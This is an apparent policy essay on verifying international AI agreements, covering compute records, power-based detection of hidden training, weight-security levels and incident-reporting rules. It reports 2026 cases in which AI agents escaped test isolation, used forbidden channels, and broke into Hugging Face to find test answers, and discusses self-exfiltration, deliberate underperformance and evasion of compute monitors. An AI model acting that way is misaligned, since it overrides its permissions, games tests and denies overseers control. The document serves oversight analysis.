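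This argument is right about failures but goes too far if applied to successes. AISI's staff did not have to be better hackers than GPT-6.2 Astra to see that it had compromised their network. Many tasks are easier to check than to do, and a security body could confidently report a success on such a task even if nobody on its staff could have achieved it.

Building the test is much harder than reading the result. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps and the NCSC. It expected the test to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. An evaluator also needs to know how to get the best performance out of a new model, and the developer's staff usually know that best. The IAEA has had to improve its methods as states found new ways to hide things, but plutonium itself doesn't change, so the agency has not had to replace its scales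 every few months.

A specialist body could hire people from the developers, borrow their tools or use trusted AI systems as testers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system might evaluate models without exposing their secrets, although they acknowledge that this would need favorable developments in AI. The body would also need to know whether the testing system was itself making a full effort. Depending on developers for elicitation creates a different problem, because the inspected party would control part of the evidence, as when inspectors rely on a plant operator's cameras.

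The best division of this work therefore depends on whether the model scores high or low. A specialist security body could report high scores without help from safety assessors, at least in fields such as cyber where success is easy to recognize. It would need evidence that the model had tried before it certified a low score, either from its own work or in a statement from the safety assessors. The statement could be short and omit transcripts. But it would be a judgment rather than a raw record, so any error in it would carry over into the certification.

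An agreement could reduce this dependence by presuming that any model trained with more than a set amount of computation is dangerous, and requiring the developer to guard it whatever its test scores. Inspectors would then need fewer test results, but they would need reliable compute records.

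## What compute records can prove and what they reveal

Compute records are the closest thing AI has to a nuclear plant's material accounts. Inspectors can ask how many chips a developer owns, how long they ran and what they did, and check whether the declared work accounts for all the computation the chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes two tests for such declarations from the IAEA. A declaration has to be correct, meaning the developer did the work it describes, and complete, meaning the developer did no other large-scale work.

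Counting chips is a better way to monitor AI training than tracking its other inputs. Training data and algorithms take up very little physical space, and electricity and water have many uses besides AI. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips, usually in large buildings that draw a lot of power.

### Counting the chips

The simplest compute record is an inventory. Krawec proposes one in which a developer or data center operator would list its chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. Networking hardware matters because chips need fast connections to train a large model together efficiently. Krawec suggests that keeping these reports confidential might make developers more willing to submit them.

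Chips can be resold, so an inventory soon goes out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry and a chain of custody that follows each chip from the factory to its users. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar registry with unique chip numbers and random audits. An auditor who picks a number from the registry and finds that chip in the right place knows that the owner hasn't passed it on.

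Chip inventories reveal the location and size of data centers, but almost nothing about the models inside. Baker and colleagues consider this information much less sensitive than details of how a company uses its chips. They acknowledge that an enemy could use the locations to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

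### Checking what the chips did

An inventory does not show whether the chips were used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Cloud companies already keep some of this information for billing, and their logs cover chip-hours, chip types, network arrangements and power use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers such logs usable now, but points out that each company sees only its own customers and that the logs miss computation in developers' own data centers. Ansari also found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on compute figures that developers reported, with no independent way to verify them.

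Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed plan for checking such figures:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each fingerprint. They then check that training with that transcript would have produced the same weights.
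4. Governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 13,300 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla within 30 days. For a run about 220 times larger, they would have to examine only 60. Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips, so this estimate needs regular updating.

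Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other work on the same chips, such as climate modeling, and suggested exempting some chips until researchers found one. Many chips already in use also lacked the necessary security features. In 2026, researchers tried to get around both problems by measuring power. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Power use is much less regular when chips answer users' requests, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

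*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the power draw of a single chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data center.

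| Study | Measurement | Ordinary workloads | Disguised training | What inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip's power, 10 million readings a second | 97% accuracy | Some disguises worked | A probe close to the chip |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases | The chip's own readings |
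| Kimpson and colleagues | Data center power, at least twice a second | At least 96% of runs detected | At least 87% of runs detected within a day | A meter outside the operator's control |

The data center meter best suits an inspectorate, because inspectors would not have to trust any of the operator's equipment. Its false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day, but Kimpson and colleagues reduce the rate to 0.1% by combining a full day of readings. Only one of the eight disguises they tried worked. With that disguise, a developer needed 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model in small experiments. If that also held for large runs, a 90-day training run would take about 170 to 330 days to complete in disguise on the same chips.

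These results come from simulated data, and the meter would also react to non-AI work with a similar rhythm. Even a perfect meter could show only that training was under way, so inspectors would still need other records to find out which model was being trained and whether an agreement allowed it.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the hardware:

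training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilization, and each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

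This is close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites that estimate and the main legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model and try to make it misbehave. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order also required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP until the government revoked it in January 2025. The example run uses about six times the EU threshold and would cross it after 14 or 15 days. It would take about 145 days to reach California's threshold.

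Inspectors can count chips and days, but utilization is harder to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. In the example, that range would put the total anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The uncertainty hardly matters for the EU threshold, which any utilization above about 6.5% would cross. Crossing California's threshold in 90 days would require 64% utilization, and the developer would know best whether it had achieved that. The total also depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit, so the same run in 8-bit format, still at 40% utilization, would total 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cross both thresholds.

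The second estimate uses the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and the active ones are those it uses to process a given token, or piece of text. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

If the developer declares 690 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the second estimate also comes to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it declares only 345 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, half the computation is left unexplained, which is about three times the EU threshold.

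Even an honest developer's accounts will not match this neatly. Baker and colleagues describe one method in which inspectors assume that the developer worked efficiently, calculate how many chip-hours it should have needed, and compare that with the number it used. The example run used 43.2 million chip-hours. If the inspectors assume 50% utilization, which is common in training, they will expect only 34.6 million. The developer did nothing wrong, but the unexplained 8.6 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

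This gap is 20% of the total, compared with the 1% measurement uncertainty that the IAEA expects at a plutonium reprocessing plant. Inspectors could rule out a second run of the same size, but not one a quarter as large. Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers run more efficiently and checking whether the power pattern fits the declared work. Both should reduce the gap, but they require inspectors to learn more about how the developer trains its models.

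### What the same numbers give away

The two estimates are most useful together, but anyone who has one of them can use it to work out a missing part of the other. Suppose the developer withholds the number of parameters, but its record shows the chips, time, utilization and 15 trillion training tokens. A reader can then calculate:

active parameters ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 15 trillion) ≈ 690 billion

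A reader who knows only that utilization was between 35% and 45% can still estimate that the model has between about 600 and 780 billion parameters. A competitor could use this estimate to work out roughly what the model costs to run, since each token takes about 1.4 trillion operations. The competitor would also learn that the developer used about 22 training tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. This ratio reveals a design choice, because many developers train smaller models on more data to make them cheaper to run.

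Withholding the number of tokens would prevent this calculation, but detailed logs contain other clues. Kimpson and colleagues note that the rhythm of training depends on the size of the model, the amount of data it processes before each update, and how the developer divides the work among chips. A meter that detects training by its rhythm therefore also records some information about the design. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable.

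Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because it does not read weights, training data or settings. This is an advantage, and readings taken once a second probably reveal much less than a probe that takes 10 million a second. But the readings could still show when a major training run began and ended. Over several months, they might also show how many shorter experiments came before it, which would help a rival guess when the next model was due.

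The transcripts in Shavit's plan are far more sensitive. They contain the training data, the settings and the share of training that used particular methods, and a competitor who had them could reproduce much of the developer's work. Shavit therefore wanted developers to submit hashes of the transcripts, short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents, and to check the transcripts securely with the inspectors. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that declarations of how a company uses its chips would contain its core intellectual property, including weights and algorithms.

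### What safety assessors do with the same records

Safety assessors use compute records first to decide which models to test. Belfield points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Computation can be measured earlier. An assessor who saw the example run cross the EU threshold after two weeks would have about two and a half months to prepare tests before the run finished. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of, so a large training run may deserve scrutiny even if no test has found a problem.

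Compute records can also reveal heavy use of a model inside the company that made it, which outsiders cannot see by testing public products. If the developer ran the finished model on its 20,000 chips at 10% utilization, they could produce about 1.4 million tokens a second, enough for some 29,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second. If those copies were doing the company's research with access to its systems, a safety assessor would want to know, even if the company did not plan to release the model. Ansari's companion paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), notes that the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but that regulators have barely worked out how to apply it there.

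Records of further training show whether a test result is still current, since a developer might submit a model for testing and then continue to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²² FLOP. It also proposes a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. The example cluster would reach that limit in about three and a half hours, and a run that short could easily go unnoticed in a log that recorded only monthly totals.

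Security verifiers also need to know about further training, because it may break an agreement. Both groups could use the same log without relying on each other's conclusions, but they need different amounts of detail. To check a FLOP limit, a verifier needs to know only how much computation was used and on which model. A safety assessor also needs to know the kind of training, because a few hours of training a model to refuse dangerous requests would look much the same in a log of chip-hours as a few hours of training it to hack.

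### Could a security body rely on compute alone?

A limit on chip ownership would give a security body the most independence. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could enforce it by checking what each party owns and looking for hidden clusters, without learning how anyone uses the chips. Inspectors would need no safety findings and would see few secrets. But the limit would be crude, because it would restrict medical research and weather forecasting on those chips as much as frontier AI.

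A limit on training compute is more precise. It requires some information about how developers use their chips, but inspectors still would not have to test models. Its main weakness is that computation is only a rough guide to danger. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, and four of them give figures for banned training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of these would ban the example run, and the other two would allow it with a license or monitoring.

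Any fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match the example model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP in under three years. Recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation organization METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

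METR also estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. These figures come from two companies and do not show how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than more compute. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October and credited one model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. Compute still matters, but a compute limit set in 2024 would allow considerably more capable models today.

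Reinforcement learning further complicates compute accounting. A model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer reinforces the ones that succeed. The chips spend much of their time generating these attempts, which looks much like serving customers and takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, rather than the six assumed by the usual formula for training. An inspector who applied that formula could therefore get the wrong total. Of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, only the one by Scher and colleagues gives a figure for training after the initial run.

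Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason longer, make repeated attempts or use tools. Ansari found that none of the main compute thresholds covered this kind of computation. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it used enough computation on each task. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the tradeoff surely varies by task. Still, AISI thought that more time might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol at Zero Energy too.

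Small models can gain abilities from large ones by training on their answers. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit in the strictest proposed ban. A compute record would show how little compute the small model took to train, but not how much its developer had used on the large one, unless inspectors linked the two.

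Developers might also avoid attention by training across many small sites. Rahman calculates that a well-funded developer could exceed the legal thresholds this way, although the cost rises steeply at the largest scales. In response, Rahman recommends chip tracking, financial investigation and whistleblower protection.

Supporters of compute limits reply that chips are still the best thing to control because they are expensive, countable and made by few companies. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the specialized goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Few other organizations could secretly assemble 20,000 advanced chips. But Belfield concedes that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training greatly reduced the need for large clusters.

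This reply is convincing for the most expensive models of the day, which are also the most likely to have new abilities. It is less convincing for older abilities, which become cheaper to reproduce over time. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep an ability out of reach indefinitely. They see its purpose as giving governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defenses.

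Governments could also lower the limits as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest timing these changes by using broad capability tests to check whether newer models achieve the same results with less computation. A security body would then depend on model evaluators for occasional revisions of the rules, but not for a judgment of each model. An evaluation error would affect the general limit rather than conceal a violation by one developer. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research into more efficient training. Inspectors would have to enforce that restriction through interviews and whistleblowers as well as chip records.

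Better measuring equipment may take years to arrive. In the hardware paper, Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari also warns that chip production may become less concentrated in the meantime. Inspectors who started before the meters were in place would have to rely on inventories, billing logs and power meters.

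None of these records would help much once someone had copied a finished model. If all 690 billion parameters of the example model are active and each takes up one byte, the weights occupy 690 gigabytes. They would fit on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. A thief could therefore use eight chips to run a model that took 20,000 to train. Even Scher and colleagues would require registration only above 16 chips.

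## Weight theft and loss of control

A thief who copies a model's weights gains all its abilities and can bypass or remove most of the developer's protections. The developer cannot recall the copy or see how the thief uses it. A security verifier would class the theft as a diversion of the weights, but it also matters to a safety assessor, because even a sound judgment of the developer's protections no longer covers every copy of the model.

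A model that copied its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration, would create much the same problem. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers both events in one definition, as access to weights in secure storage, or their transfer out of it, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The code stops requiring protection against theft once anyone can download a more capable model, presumably because a thief would then gain little.

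### How well developers guard weights

Security specialists often rate defenses by the attackers they would stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues did this for AI in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organization RAND that set out five security levels.

| Level | Attackers that the defenses should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
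| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, notes that developers do not publicly state their levels. Their levels in 2025 and 2026 must therefore be inferred.

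Developers who sign the EU code, published in 2025, commit to protecting their models at least against insiders and non-state attackers. The code describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with no existing access to the company. This standard is close to SL3, but a promise to meet it is weaker evidence than a test.

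Events in July 2026 suggest that practice lagged behind. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders, and these agents started with access similar to an insider's. OpenAI may have guarded its most valuable weights more strictly than this cluster, and it tightened its controls afterward. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* introduced a first version of a detailed standard for the highest level only in May 2026, so probably no developer had reached SL5 by then. The leading developers are probably near SL3 in some parts of their systems and below it in others, and a determined state could probably steal from any of them.

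The techniques and know-how that make models better are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to these insights and identifies 44 ways to steal them. An employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation, whereas stealing weights requires moving a file from one computer to another, which gives investigators something to look for.

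### Three explanations for one alert

Suppose a developer's monitoring detects a copy of a model's weights on a machine that should not have one, or a model using an account that should be idle. The cause could be an outside attacker, an employee, or the model itself acting beyond its authority.

Investigators would start with records the developer should already have. The European Commission's code calls for a registry of every device that stores unreleased weights, alerts when anyone copies them to a device the developer does not manage, strict limits on which people and software can access the weights, and intrusion detection on all networks. The registry lists only the copies the developer knows about, so investigators would also have to look for traces of copying.

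The file's size gives the security team time to notice a transfer, especially if the developer limits outgoing traffic. The 690-gigabyte model in the earlier example would take about an hour and a half to send at one gigabit per second, but more than six days at 10 megabits per second. Network records can show how much data left and where it went, but not who intended the transfer.

| | Outside attacker | Insider | Model beyond its authority |
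|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Logins from unfamiliar devices or places | Valid logins, but to files the person's job does not require | Activity under accounts set up for tests or agents |
| Network records | Traffic to servers with no link to the company | Transfers to personal devices or storage | Connections from an environment that should have none |
| Account controls | Whose password or key leaked, and when | Who had permission, and who granted it | What the run could reach, and whether other runs shared its account |
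| Further evidence | Intelligence on known groups | Interviews, personnel files, building entry records | Transcripts of the run, the model's written reasoning, training records |

Most of this evidence can mislead. When an attacker uses an engineer's stolen password, the logins look like the engineer's. An engineer who wants to steal weights could have an agent do it and then blame the agent. An agent that breaks into a company using someone else's exposed password looks to that company like any other intruder. Two explanations can also be true at once, as when an outsider plants instructions that an agent follows.

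The EU code partly avoids the problem by classifying AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees, industrial spies and accidental leaks. This is sensible for prevention, since tight access limits work against all of them. It is less helpful to an investigator, who has to find out which one was responsible.

The nuclear rule on diversion does not require inspectors to establish a purpose. A security verifier could follow the same approach and report that a copy of the weights had left the declared locations, without establishing who or what moved it. That finding would not depend on an alignment test. But the verifier could not yet tell governments whether the cause was a hostile state, a careless employee or a model that might do it again.

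### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was behind the attack when it disclosed it on July 16, according to Fortune (2026). Its staff first tried to defend the company with a model from a leading US developer, but they were slowed down by the model's cyber protections, which were meant to prevent misuse. They then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

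OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same event:

- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its own research network, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face.
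- On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Its investigators had also come across the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face had been looking for an outside attacker, while OpenAI had been investigating odd behavior during a test. Ordinary security evidence linked the two investigations. Explaining the behavior required different evidence, mainly transcripts of the agents' reasoning and records of how OpenAI had trained them.

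OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no human directed the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both ran with reduced protections. The agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Some agents refused to join in and called the activity unethical in their written reasoning.

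The agents clearly acted outside their authority, so whether this was loss of control depends on the second half of the definition. OpenAI was able to stop the tests soon after the July 19 alert, but by then agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days. OpenAI could have stopped them earlier if it had understood what they were doing. It later calculated that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

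OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration by Anthropic and its testing partner had left them connected.

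The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. An inspectorate that relied on victims to report intrusions would have missed both cases. Anthropic's first scan of the transcripts also overlooked a set of runs, in which it later found a fourth incident, from January.

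Anthropic found no attempt by its models to copy themselves or deliberately escape. It judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A developer has an interest in the milder label, although Anthropic disclosed the incidents unprompted and criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone. The label also affects who should follow up, since an operational failure calls for better network configuration and an alignment failure calls for more training.

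Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test and the model then took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. Because the network was set up as the testers intended, the problem was the model's conduct rather than a misconfiguration.

In all these cases, the developers reported model activity in the wrong place, rather than missing weights.

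### What developers must report

California's SB 53 and the EU code both set rules for reporting incidents, but they draw the line in different places. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted in September 2025, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
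- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury; and
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

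Weight theft is therefore not reportable in California unless someone gets hurt. This limit was deliberate, since a bill analysis from the California Legislature records an amendment that narrowed certain categories to incidents that result in harm. The amendment spares developers from reporting minor breaches, but it also removes the report when a security verifier would find it most useful, before the thief has used the model.

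The EU code calls for a report when a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes theft and self-exfiltration of weights. Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough, and a report is called for even if nobody is hurt.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Within 5 days |
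| A model copies its own weights out, and nobody is hurt | Only if it meets the deception test | Within 5 days |
| A model breaks into another company, and nobody is hurt | Only if it meets the deception test or causes catastrophic damage | Within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| Loss of control causes a death | Within 15 days | Within 10 days |

California's deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, and the EU code's runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on July 20, so the code's five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25 if the code applied to the models concerned. In California, the incident would have been reportable only if getting around the controls counted as deception of OpenAI and showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute both points.

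The EU code has its own weakness, which is that its wording about a model's involvement *leading to* a breach fits a break-in by a model better than the theft of one. The code also states that definitions in the AI Act override its own. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and does not list stolen weights. A developer might therefore argue that a theft that has not yet caused harm falls outside the legal duty. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act, because recital 115, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says developers should guard against accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and model theft. The code is also optional, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*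 (2025) explains.

Neither California nor the EU has separate channels for reporting weight theft and loss of control. In California, reports of both go to the Office of Emergency Services. In the EU, they go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. California also requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Which authority is appropriate depends on the nature of the incident, so the developer has to choose one when it is least likely to know what has happened.

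The EU code handles uncertainty better than California's rules because developers can report an incident before they have analyzed its root causes. The first report covers the dates, harm, known chain of events and response. Developers must then update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving them. In California, an event in which nobody is hurt may be reportable only if a model deceived its developer, so the developer has to understand the cause before it knows whether to report.

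These differences will matter more if governments begin to exchange reports, because a government that received no report of a theft could not pass one on. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission called for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

### One investigation or two?

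The case for separate investigators starts with the response a theft requires. Someone has to identify the thief, find out where the copy went and try to stop its use, perhaps through arrests, sanctions or covert action. Security agencies have the legal powers and informants for this work, and they will not want to share their sources with machine-learning researchers, whose expertise in alignment would add little to the search for the thief.

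Faulty model behavior needs different work. After the July incident, OpenAI began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. An intelligence agency has no particular skill in this. Separate investigators might also correct each other's biases, since a security agency may be quick to suspect a hostile state and a developer's researchers to suspect their training data.

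OpenAI divided its outside reviews along these lines. In updates to its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check what the models had done inside the affected networks, while METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research assessed the models' behavior. METR and Redwood published their own report. But OpenAI arranged these reviews after it knew its own models were responsible.

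The weeks before this was known show the danger of separating security work from safety work too early. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal service. They closed the security holes, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications. They repaired the service as they might have after any intrusion, and the agents soon found another way out.

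Supporters of separate bodies could fairly reply that this was a failure of communication inside one company, and that two agencies with a legal duty to inform each other might do better. French nuclear safety inspectors have such a duty toward their security colleagues. But a duty to pass on relevant findings works only if the people who hold the findings can tell which ones are relevant to the other agency. For AI incidents, the agencies would therefore have to share raw alerts and transcripts as well as conclusions, which would be close to running a joint investigation.

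OpenAI responded by bringing the two kinds of expert together at the start. Its monitoring system now alerts both researchers and security engineers when a model does something misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, even if they have not yet determined the cause.

Most of the urgent steps are the same whether the culprit is a spy, an employee or a model. The developer should stop suspicious runs, replace exposed credentials, lock down the weights and preserve the records. OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage instead of deleting them, which keeps them available as evidence. The main conflict is over when to intervene. Counterintelligence officers sometimes leave a spy in place to see where the information goes, but leaving a misbehaving model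 running could let it break into another company. One person or body needs the authority to make that decision before anyone is sure of the cause.

The different remedies therefore justify separate follow-up, but a joint team should investigate first and hold the evidence until it can identify the cause. A security agency could then pursue a thief without waiting for safety assessors to judge the model's alignment, and the assessors could demand retraining without learning how the agency tracks foreign spies. If an outsider had hijacked an AI agent, both would need to follow up.

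Some thefts would not need the joint stage. If an informant reported that a foreign intelligence service had obtained a copy of the weights by bribing an employee, a security agency could investigate alone. It would still have to tell the safety assessors that an unprotected copy existed, because they would need to reconsider how much harm the model could do.

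## What each function could reveal about the other

A joint investigation gives people from different agencies access to the same transcripts, logs and training records, and routine inspections would expose some of the same material. A security inspector checking weights and chips might learn safety information that would help an attacker or a rival. Secrecy rules meant to protect security might keep safety findings from the developers, regulators, researchers and citizens who need them.

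Nuclear inspectors also see secrets, but AI secrets are easier to use. Someone who learns a reactor's layout still has to build the reactor, while a few pages of notes on training methods could save a competent competitor months of failed experiments.

### What a security inspector might learn

An inspector needs little more than a storage registry and access logs to confirm that an unreleased model's weights are where the developer declared them to be. To decide how closely the model should be guarded, the inspector also needs capability results, and trusting a low score requires evidence that the model did not deliberately underperform. At each step, the inspector sees more of what the safety staff know.

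| Information | Who would gain | How long it stays useful | Would a summary do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers who want better scores; for weapons questions, also attackers | Until evaluators replace them, but weapons knowledge can stay dangerous for decades | Usually: the subject, difficulty and score |
| Failed protections | People who want to misuse the public model | Until the developer fixes them | Yes for a verifier, no for the staff who have to fix them |
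| Alignment weaknesses | Attackers who want to manipulate AI agents | Until retraining, or longer if the next model shares them | Usually, except when a low score is in doubt |
| Ways of drawing out capability | Anyone holding stolen weights; rival developers | Months, and some will work on later models | Partly: a verifier must know how hard the evaluators tried |
| Training methods | Rival developers | Until rivals find something as good | Yes for a compute limit, no for a claim about the pace of research |

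The time spans are rough estimates. One guide is how far open-weight models trail the frontier, which AISI put at 6 to 10 months in its cyber tests in 2025. Other developers had matched the leaders' results within a year, whether or not they used the same methods.

A summary of failed protections is enough for a security verifier, who doesn't need the requests that got past them. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get around its refusals is harmless to publish, but the other 8.5% of requests would show people how to misuse the model.

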